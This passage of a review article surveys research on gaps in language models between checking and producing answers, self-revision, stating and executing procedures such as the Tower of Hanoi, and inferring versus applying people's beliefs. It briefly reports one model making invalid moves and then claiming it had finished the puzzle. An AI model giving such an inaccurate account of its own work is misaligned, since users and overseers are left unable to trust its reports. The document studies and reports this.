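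The researchers acknowledge that no one can easily check whether *r* is close to 1 in a real model. They also scored fixed sets of candidate answers and did not show that the answer a model would give on its own improves.

### When checking is easier

The verification advantage is the amount by which a model is better at checking answers than at producing them. Raw percentages exaggerate it, because guessing helps with yes-or-no questions but hardly at all with open ones. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract what a model could score without looking at the answers. If a share α of the proposed answers is wrong, their measure of useful checking is

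(1 − α) · P(accepts a right answer) + α · P(rejects a wrong answer) − max(α, 1 − α)

When only one proposal in ten is wrong, a checker that accepts everything is already 90% accurate, and only accuracy above that counts.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, used a more practical measure. They had each model produce many answers, discarded the ones it rated poorly, and calculated how much more accurate the remaining answers were than the full set. For Model A, the gain is 91 − 60 = 31 percentage points, and for Model B it is zero. In their tests, the smallest models gained nothing in mathematics, and most models gained nothing on questions that only require retrieving information.

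Checking is easier than producing for different reasons in different tasks. The puzzle with the target of 52 requires a search for the right change, but anyone can check a proposed solution with two multiplications and an addition. Recalling a fact means picking it out of everything one could say, while recognising it requires only a yes or no. Davidson and colleagues add that in matters of taste, people can recognise great writing they could never produce. But checking isn't always easier. To check that 89,541 − 9,374 = 80,167, a model more or less has to do the subtraction again.

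To find out how models become better at checking facts than at supplying them, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact and tested them throughout training. The models could tell true statements from false ones before they could supply the answers themselves. They could do neither with too little training, and most could do both with enough, so the advantage in checking existed only in between.

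After further training on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the invented answers much faster than the ability to recognise them. When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a changed fact, such as a different cure, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. The training text never stated that the old answer was now false. Davidson and colleagues call this a multi-verse state. A test of whether a model endorses its own answers would miss this state, because it makes the model inaccurate without making it reject those answers.

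The study could not control what commercial models had read, so it used subjects with different amounts of written coverage: share prices get the most, basketball scores less and winning lottery numbers the least. Recent events also generally get more coverage than old ones. GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash followed the same pattern as the small models. They tended to be good at both tasks for recent, well-covered events and to have the advantage for older or more obscure ones. They never became good at both tasks for the lottery numbers.

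The basketball figures also show how a verification advantage can produce inconsistency. If GPT 5.4 gave 100 scores, 50 of them right, and judged them as accurately as it judged the scores in the test, it would accept 40 of the right scores and 6 of the wrong ones. It would reject 54 of its own answers, and 87% of those it accepted would be right.

That is probably too optimistic, because a model has more trouble spotting its own mistakes than a tester's false scores. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. The paper reports that every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high as for other models' wrong answers. This would help explain why Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, found that models were not reliably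 better at choosing among their own answers than at producing one. It also fits the results of Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who tested 37 models and found that filtering answers improved accuracy least when a model checked its own.

### Revising an answer without outside help

A model that can recognise its mistakes should be able to improve an answer by reviewing it, but models did badly in early tests of this. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

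Earlier studies had reported large improvements from self-correction, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with this procedure but that the gains disappeared without it.

Those results describe models from 2023, and the title's "yet" was well chosen. In a test of 29 open models, Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found that revision reduced accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang explains the mixed results with a simple identity:

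change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) · *R* − *A* · *H*

*A* is the accuracy of the first answers, *R* is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and *H* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Llama-3.1-8B got 17.4% of the mathematics problems right at first. Revision corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its right answers wrong. Its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points because it had far more wrong answers than right ones to begin with. If a model starts at 95.5%, as GPT-4 did, and revision makes 2% of its right answers wrong, revision must correct 42% of its wrong answers to keep its accuracy from falling.

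A successful revision is not necessarily evidence of good checking either, because the second pass gives the model another attempt at the problem. Llama may have solved some problems from scratch without identifying the errors in its first answers.

The separate review has also become less important, because many reasoning models check their work before they give an answer. Lu and colleagues searched models' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models, but in 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Developers can also train models directly to check their work, as Chen, Wang and colleagues did with three small models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026).

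### What a "no" can mean

A model that rejects its own correct answer may have been unsure of it. Suppose it gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If it has to answer, the first is the best choice. If someone then asks whether that answer is correct, "no" is the better reply, because the answer is more likely wrong than right. Both replies follow from the same probabilities, so they are consistent. This could explain some rejections of old basketball scores, but it is unlikely to explain a rejection of 7 + 8 = 15.

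A validator may also be stricter than the task requires. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes one model for judging mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of incorrect solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. More often, validators are too lenient. On a different set of mathematics problems, a language model used as a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A model's threshold for accepting an answer can also change without any gain in knowledge. With more reasoning effort, GPT 5.4 became more likely to accept both true and false statements, but Davidson and colleagues found no meaningful change in its overall accuracy.

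Testers can remove the effect of the threshold by making the model choose between two answers, as Li and colleagues did in some of their tasks. The threshold also doesn't affect the correlation that RankAlign measures, because subtracting a fixed amount from every validator score leaves the correlation unchanged. A validator that rejects every answer can therefore still rank the answers exactly as the generator does.

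The wording of the checking prompt also matters. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Llama-2 solved 62.0% of the mathematics problems at first. After one round of revision, it solved 43.5% when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems and 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. Zhang compared five prompts on the same first answers from 11 models. A neutral prompt did the least damage, while more forceful instructions to switch made models abandon more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. A model that drops a correct answer after such an instruction may be complying with the prompt.

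Misunderstanding becomes a better explanation when the model reliably gives the right answer but keeps rejecting it. The rejection should persist across repeated runs and different wordings, and even when the model has to choose between that answer and a wrong one. ChatGPT's "False" about 7 + 8 was one reply to one wording, so it met none of these conditions. It could have come from poor arithmetic or trouble with the true-or-false format, and rephrasing the question a few times would have helped to tell which.

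## Stating a procedure and carrying it out

A long procedure gives a model many more chances to go wrong than a one-step problem like adding 7 and 8, even if the model can state every rule. A common example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one.

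The solution is short. To move *n* disks, move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, and then move the other *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves: 7 for three disks, 127 for seven and 1,023 for ten.

*BeyondBench* (2025) describes how Qwen3-4B, a small open model, attempted the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven disks. Its first 22 moves were correct. At move 23 it put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3, and it then listed about 40 more invalid moves. It stopped at move 63, which would have been the right number of moves for six disks, and reported that all the disks had reached the target peg.

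### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, made such puzzles the subject of a public dispute. The researchers, who worked at Apple, wanted tasks that they could make longer without changing the rules, and whose every move a program could check. They used the Tower of Hanoi and three others:

- **Checkers Jumping.** A row has *n* red checkers, an empty space and *n* blue checkers. The two colours must change places by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
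- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** Stacks of blocks must be rearranged into a given order.

The main experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks. R1 still solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles but failed with nine. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty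 of tokens left.

The number of moves did not determine the difficulty. Claude with reasoning almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but made its first mistake around the fourth move of an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer examples of River Crossing.

They then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, but accuracy in both the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. They had expected the algorithm to help, since following a procedure should take much less work than discovering one.

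If the models already knew the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, providing it would add nothing, and the failures must have come from carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues ran the Checkers Jumping test to answer the objection that the Tower of Hanoi was too familiar. But the Tower of Hanoi is the better test of execution, because the pseudocode they supplied for Checkers Jumping is a search that tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends. A model that follows it faithfully still has to find the solution, and may have to try far more moves than the 24 needed to solve the puzzle with four checkers of each colour.

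### Output limits, impossible puzzles and code

Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus. Its most damaging point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The original study had included such puzzles and counted them as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs, but point out that the models were already failing with three pairs.

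Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle. It reliably solved the version with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which is easy despite its size because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. It struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. It had little trouble with two-person boats, the size Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs, so the early failure they reported was not common to all reasoning models.

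Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens, or stopped because they were about to. At ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for at most 12 disks, and models sometimes end a long list early with a remark that the pattern continues. But the eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. The models also made wrong moves. With eight disks, the first typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

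Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether output limits explained the collapse by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies took turns, they performed poorly from four disks onward, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rule. Output limits therefore can't explain most of the collapse.

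Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials. Lawsen concludes that their reasoning was intact. The result is good evidence that the models knew the algorithm, because the function is a statement of it, but it is no evidence that they could carry it out, because a Lua interpreter would make the 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appears in both studies, shows a gap in the sense used here, because it could state the procedure for 15 disks but could not carry it out for eight.

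### How small errors compound

If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes *t* moves without a mistake with probability *p*ᵗ. The shortest solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, so a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would complete it with probability 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
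|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

A model that makes 999 moves in 1,000 correctly would fail the ten-disk puzzle almost two times in three. Someone who saw only the final scores might conclude that it did not understand the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues ran R1 at a temperature of zero and found that the collapse remained, so random sampling was not the main cause. Errors could still compound, since a model's most probable move can also be wrong.

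Still, a constant error rate per move does not fit their results. If Claude solved the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time, its accuracy per move would be about 99.8%, and it should have solved the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time, but it almost never did. A first mistake around move 50 suggests an error rate closer to 2% per move. The models made mistakes more often in larger puzzles, even near the beginning of the solution, and compounding errors alone don't explain why.

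### Supplying both the plan and the knowledge

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires almost nothing except execution. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The model is thus given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary).

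With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, which implies an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, even though small models have all the knowledge the task requires.

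If accuracy is constant, the number of steps that a model can complete without error with probability *s* is

H = ln *s* / ln *p*

For *s* = 0.5, a model with 99% accuracy per step can complete about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% can complete about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a short test can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long.

However, accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone reduced their accuracy. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue a history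 full of errors with more errors. Very large models handled long conversations well, but earlier errors still affected them. Qwen3's reasoning models were not affected by earlier errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Self-conditioning cannot easily explain the Tower of Hanoi results. A model's first wrong move comes after only correct moves in the answer, though its reasoning may contain failed attempts. The puzzle study also used reasoning models, which seem to resist the effect, at least across separate turns.

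Reasoning models could also do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed six at most. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one per 10,000 steps. The task is easier than the Tower of Hanoi in one respect, because numbers can be added in any order, while each move of a disk depends on the moves before it.

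Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, removed the long history by making a separate request for every move. Each request gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. Error rates stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. This suggests that the models in the earlier studies went wrong mainly because they had to keep track of a long solution, and less because each move is harder with more disks.

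To remove the remaining errors, the researchers repeated each request until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with one wrong answer, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. Using GPT-4.1 mini, which is not a reasoning model, the system solved the 20-disk puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. When GPT-4.1 mini was run twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, there was no step it got wrong in both runs, as one would expect if its errors were slips rather than the result of a consistently wrong rule.

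### The claim of an architectural split

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, gives a much less optimistic explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, yet when it explained how to compare decimals, it used the same two numbers as an example and compared them correctly. Zhang calls this a "computational split-brain syndrome" and argues that it comes from how language models are designed and trained, so more data, larger models or better prompts would not remove it.

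Zhang's argument has three parts. First, a model's representation of a token mixes all its uses, so "9.11" is associated with a date. When Zhang gave the small model LLaMA2-7B the words "9.11 is a", it continued with words such as "day" and "tragedy", while "9.9 is a" led to "number" and "decimal". Second, the model's layers cannot calculate products exactly, so they learn to store patterns of answers. Third, a model trained to predict text learns to predict explanations of multiplication and worked multiplications separately, and nothing makes the explanation guide the calculation.

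As evidence for the third part, Zhang compared LLaMA2-7B's internal representations of 250 arithmetic problems, each written as an instruction, as an equation and as a word problem with its answer. The instructions formed clusters far from the other two. But an instruction such as "first break one number into parts" differs from "56 × 76 = 4256" in vocabulary, length and purpose, so any system that represents text well should separate them. The distance does not show that one cannot influence the other. (How a model actually adds two numbers, and whether this matches its own account, is a matter for experiments on its internal workings.)

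The mathematical argument also rests on a false premise. Multiplication of whole numbers is in TC⁰, the class of problems that very shallow circuits of a certain kind can solve, but Zhang states that it lies outside this class and concludes that a model cannot multiply in one pass. That conclusion does not follow, though training may not find a way to do it. Zhang also accepts a proof that written intermediate steps let a model solve a much larger class of problems, but excludes such reasoning from the analysis.

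Zhang nevertheless predicts that the split will persist in reasoning models. GPT-5's 2,176 additions are evidence against the strong version of this claim, that reliable execution is impossible. They are compatible with a weaker version, that a model may explain a procedure correctly and still not use it, especially when it answers without working through the steps. Claude's correct comparison inside its own explanation fits the weaker version better.

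### Execution in 2026

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open models, without tools, complete arithmetic procedures with steps such as "S₅ = S₄ / S₂". Average accuracy fell from 63% on five-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. It also fell by about 24 percentage points when steps could refer to results from up to seven steps earlier instead of only the latest result.

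Some of the difficulty came from the very large values that repeated multiplication produces. But even when every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 33.6%. Among the models that showed their work, the most common first mistake was an arithmetic slip. Losing track of the procedure, for instance by skipping a step or using the wrong earlier result, accounted for 22.5% of first mistakes in the shortest procedures and 36.3% in the longest. In the longest procedures, 43.1% of the answers counted as incorrect were missing or unreadable rather than miscalculated. Panda and colleagues tested no commercial models, so their figures don't describe the best systems of 2026.

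*ScratchWorld* (2026) tests how well models predict what will happen in a world controlled by a program. Giving models the program helped a great deal, but a gap of 44.6 points remained, which the study attributes to execution. More reasoning effort did not close the gap, and general-purpose tools helped some models and hurt others.

Feedback can greatly improve a model's performance. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning solved 0.3% of 300 puzzles when it had to answer directly. When it could check its progress and correct itself, it solved 9 of 30, none of which it had solved directly. With extended reasoning, the gain was much smaller, from 28.6% to 33.3% on 84 puzzles. These puzzles require finding a solution as well as executing it, so the gain doesn't measure execution alone.

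### Does running code count?

A model that can run programs does not have to move the disks itself, so Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already knows the answer and wants to test whether the student understands the method. *From Proof to Program* (2025) provides some evidence for their concern. It found that tools raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points, but that the models' reasoning became shallower, and less coherent the more often they used the tools.

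The comparison works best for a tool that supplies the method, but a student who writes an integration program has to know how to integrate. Similarly, most people would accept a working Tower of Hanoi program as better evidence of understanding than 1,023 moves written out by hand. However, this program is in many textbooks, so a model could reproduce it from memory, as Ryle's chess player recites maxims. A variant of the puzzle would be a better test. For example, if disks may not move directly between the first and third pegs, the puzzle takes 3ⁿ − 1 moves and the usual program breaks the rules. A model that adapts the program, runs it and corrects its own mistakes has applied its knowledge of the procedure, even though the computer makes the moves.

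It also matters whether a test measures the model or the system built around it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent of this kind as a language model plus a harness, the code that calls the model, runs its tools and keeps track of its state. Meyerson and colleagues' system solved the 20-disk puzzle, but its harness stored the position, requested each move and counted the votes. GPT-4.1 mini applied the rule one move at a time and never carried out the whole procedure. The combined system is what matters to someone who needs the puzzle solved, but its success can't be credited to the model alone.

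Writing code does not always spare a model from carrying out a procedure itself. As Sinha and colleagues note, many kinds of reasoning are hard to turn into a program, and using several tools correctly is itself a procedure. For example, a model booking a flight may have to check the times, baggage allowance and reviews for every option before it applies a discount, and it can describe that plan correctly but still skip the baggage check on the ninth flight.

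## Inferring what a person knows and predicting what they will do

Predicting what someone will do also takes a short procedure. The predictor works out what the person knows, then asks what anyone who knew only that would do. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models that can do the first step can also do the second. A later version of the study added newer models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.

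In their main example, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models had to answer three questions about each such story, choosing between two answers every time:

- **Awareness.** Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- **Behaviour.** Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- **Judgment.** Mary paid for the chips and did not report the mould. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

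The second and third answers depend on the first. If Mary knew about the mould, she would probably report it, and buying the can would be odd. Since she can't see into the can, she will pay for it, which is reasonable. Gu and colleagues consider the judgment question the hardest because a model must first work out what an unaware shopper would do. But the question already states what Mary did, so knowing that she was unaware might be enough to answer it.

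The stories cover ten kinds of situation, such as hidden flaws in second-hand goods and cheating in an exam on another floor. They don't use words like "sees" and "notices", so a model has to infer what the character knows. Four language models wrote 3,600 stories, and three annotators checked each one. Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 stories in which no annotator found a fault, which gave 3,441 questions.

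The annotators confirmed that the hidden fact was unexpected and hard to notice, and that each action was likely only for someone with the matching knowledge. They did not rate whether the action was reasonable, and some answers in the key are debatable. In one story, William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a coworker invites him to a volleyball tournament and expects him to accept enthusiastically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reasoning included the possibility that the coworker did not know about the bite, but its answer was still that the expectation was unreasonable, because William could have other reasons to decline. This answer counts as an error even though it is defensible.

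### Awareness without prediction

Gu and colleagues tested 21 models. These are five of the stronger ones:

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

All five models correctly identified that characters like Mary were unaware, but four of them scored at least 30 points lower when predicting the characters' behaviour, and all five scored lower still when judging it. Only o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored above 80% on predicting behaviour.

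The percentages also give a lower limit for the error rate on judgment questions after a correct awareness answer. GPT-4o got 4.4% of the awareness questions and 84.7% of the judgment questions wrong. Even if it misjudged every story where it got the awareness question wrong, it still misjudged 84% of the remaining stories. Corrected for guessing, this lower limit is an error rate of 1.68, which is far worse than chance.

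To compare models with people, Gu and colleagues collected human answers to all three questions about 50 of the stories. People did well on each kind of question, and their accuracy fell much less than the models' did from awareness to behaviour and judgment. With 50 questions of each kind, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The comparison also favours people on behaviour, because the researchers had already discarded stories in which annotators disagreed with the expected actions. They had not filtered the judgment questions this way, so people's consistency on those questions is more informative.

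A high awareness score doesn't necessarily show that a model can infer what a person knows. Every story has an unaware character, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, scored 91.8%, while the larger 3B version scored 62.1%. This suggests that the 1B model tends to answer "no" more than that it better understands what characters know. Gu and colleagues left out stories with informed characters because a model can answer those correctly from the facts alone, without tracking anyone's beliefs, but including them would have exposed this tendency.

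### Reminders and reasoning

If a model can identify that Mary is unaware but doesn't use this in its next answer, reminding it should help. Gu and colleagues put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt before asking the next question. They also tried two prompts for written reasoning. In the general one, they told the model to think step by step, and in the specific one, they also told it to think carefully about what each person is aware of.

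| Model and question | No help | General reasoning | Reminder | Specific reasoning | Reminder and specific reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, behaviour | 49.5% | 62.8% | 82.8% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, behaviour | 58.2% | 57.2% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 94.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | 67.0% | 77.2% | 96.9% | 92.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o, judgment | 15.3% | 39.2% | 42.2% | 86.7% | 94.7% |
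| Llama 3.1 405B, judgment | 10.0% | 35.2% | 25.8% | 79.9% | 90.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgment | 24.9% | 39.4% | 84.1% | 77.8% | 96.5% |

A reminder containing only the models' own earlier answer removed most of the errors about behaviour, so the models could evidently work out what an unaware person would do. General reasoning helped much less. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour's main concern would be safety, and predicted that the neighbour would call animal control instead of offering to help. When asked directly, it correctly answered that the neighbour was unaware of the snake.

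Gu and colleagues take the need for such specific hints as a sign of fragility. This is a fair warning for anyone using the models, since nobody can remind a model of every relevant belief. But the results are more favourable to the models as evidence about understanding, because often the only step they missed was considering what the character knew.

Besides stating the character's mental state, a reminder signals that mental states matter. *Jev-ToM* (2026) includes a control that separates the effect of a related question from the effect of the predicted mental state. Gu and colleagues' reminder does not separate these effects.

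### A diagnosis with two possible causes

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, set out to find the cause. They considered two hypotheses. Models might lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to a prediction, or they might have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it consistently. Their measure is

gap = accuracy on questions about mental states − accuracy on questions that apply them

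They tested three fairly small models on four sets of questions. Besides Gu and colleagues' stories, they used OpenToM, which has longer stories about characters' attitudes and what follows from events; DynToM, in which beliefs change over five scenes; and Hi-ToM, which has questions about what one person thinks another person thinks. Hi-ToM has no matching pair of question types, so it can't be used to measure the gap.

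| Model | Gu and colleagues' stories | OpenToM | DynToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21.0 | 8.5 | −7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.9 | 5.2 | 13.7 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 63.6 | −0.8 | 4.9 |

The models answered fewer than half of the mental-state questions in OpenToM and DynToM correctly, so the small gaps on these benchmarks do not indicate success. The applied questions in OpenToM are also still about beliefs, such as whether a character thinks a basket is now less full. Only Gu and colleagues' stories clearly test whether a model that correctly identifies what someone believes can predict what that person will do.

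Saxena and colleagues compared several remedies. One was the reminder. Another was to put a solved question from the same kind of situation in the prompt. They also used the solved question for a brief round of training, adjusting a small set of added weights in three steps and resetting them before the next question. On Gu and colleagues' stories, the accuracies were:

| Model and question | No help | Reminder | Solved example in the prompt | Reminder and brief training |
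|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, behaviour | 50.7% | 62.0% | 60.5% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, behaviour | 28.9% | 63.2% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B, behaviour | 69.6% | 74.8% | 73.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, judgment | 74.0% | 85.4% | 45.4% | 86.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judgment | 26.2% | 34.0% | 14.0% | 33.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B, judgment | 3.1% | 17.6% | 26.8% | 18.7% |

The reminder alone accounts for most of Llama's improvement at predicting behaviour, and training adds only 6.5 points. The solved example helped all three models predict behaviour but made two of them worse at judgment. The example was always a behaviour question, and the right answer to those questions is always the action an uninformed character would take, so a model could have learned to pick that kind of action without inferring what the character knew.

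On Hi-ToM, solved examples raised Llama's accuracy from 41.4% to 60.3% and Qwen's from 40.7% to 60.6%, though brief training worked better for GPT-oss. Scores on DynToM were harder to improve. Even with a correct table of everyone's mental states in the prompt, the three models scored only 42.2%, 22.0% and 14.5%, so reminding a model of what people believe is not always enough.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that ordinary testing underestimates what models can achieve, but they do not decide between their hypotheses. They note that an improvement after help doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge. A model that keeps making errors may still have the capacity, since another remedy might work.

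How the answers are collected also affects the scores. When Gu and colleagues had the models write the letter of an answer, Qwen-2.5-7B got 23.4% of the judgment questions right and Llama-3.1-8B got 54.6%. When Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities the models gave to the answers, Qwen got 74.0% and Llama got 26.2%. The prompts differed too, but Qwen's change from far below chance to far above it makes small models' judgment scores poor evidence of what they understand.

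### Supplying the belief

Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, ran similar tests with newer models on practical tasks. In a household simulation, six models had to choose where a particular person would look for an object. They were right in 67% to 88% of cases when the prompt did not include that person's beliefs. When it did, they were right in at least 99%, but then the model only has to read the answer from the prompt.

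In a scheduling task, a model had to plan five meetings the way someone with incomplete information about other people's calendars would. On matched cases, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out every person's beliefs correctly but produced the best plan only 67.9% of the time. In a slightly larger comparison, giving it the beliefs raised its success rate from 68.9% to 77.0% when they were in words and to 81.3% when in symbols. About a fifth of the plans were still wrong, so some of the gap comes from the difficulty of planning rather than from a failure to consider what people believe.

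### What pulls models towards the wrong answer

Planning can't explain the errors about Mary. Guessing can't either, because even GPT-5 scored significantly below chance on judgment, so something biases the models toward the wrong answer. Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings of the judgment question on three models, and none raised accuracy above 30%.

The model may answer as if Mary knew about the mould because it is the most striking thing in the prompt. GPT-4o's reasoning about the snake fits this explanation. Alternatively, the model may be giving advice. Developers train chat assistants to be helpful, and a helpful reply to a story about mouldy food is that somebody should report it. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) argues that this kind of training shifts models' predictions away from what people actually do and towards behaviour they endorse.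 If that is happening here, the model is answering what Mary should do given all the facts, and its answer is weak evidence of whether it can predict what she will do.

The stories can't separate these explanations, because an informed Mary would report the mould and a good adviser would recommend reporting it, but other stories could. Suppose Tom steals whenever he is sure of getting away with it. He is standing by the razors in a shop where the camera is broken, but he doesn't know it is broken. A model that predicts theft is following the stated fact about the camera, since no adviser would recommend stealing. Now suppose Mary has seen the mould but always pays rather than make a fuss. A model that predicts she will report it is probably giving advice.

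Testers could also ask separately what Mary should do and what she will do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses the questions "Is it right to report?" and "Do people report?" for dilemmas about reporting wrongdoing.

Advice may matter more for judgment than for behaviour. In stories about health products, models predicted what people would do nearly as well as they inferred what people knew. For instance, they predicted that an athlete who did not know that a recovery cream contained a banned substance would buy it. But they tended to call such purchases unreasonable. Since they had used the athlete's ignorance to predict the purchase, they may have judged it by its likely consequences.

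The best evidence that stating a fact in itself affects a model's replies comes from *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026). In one scene, a model speaks as a game character who knows no Spanish and overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. A companion then asks what they said. Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang subtracts the share of replies that mention the twin's fact from the share that mention the scene's own fact, so lucky guesses cancel out.

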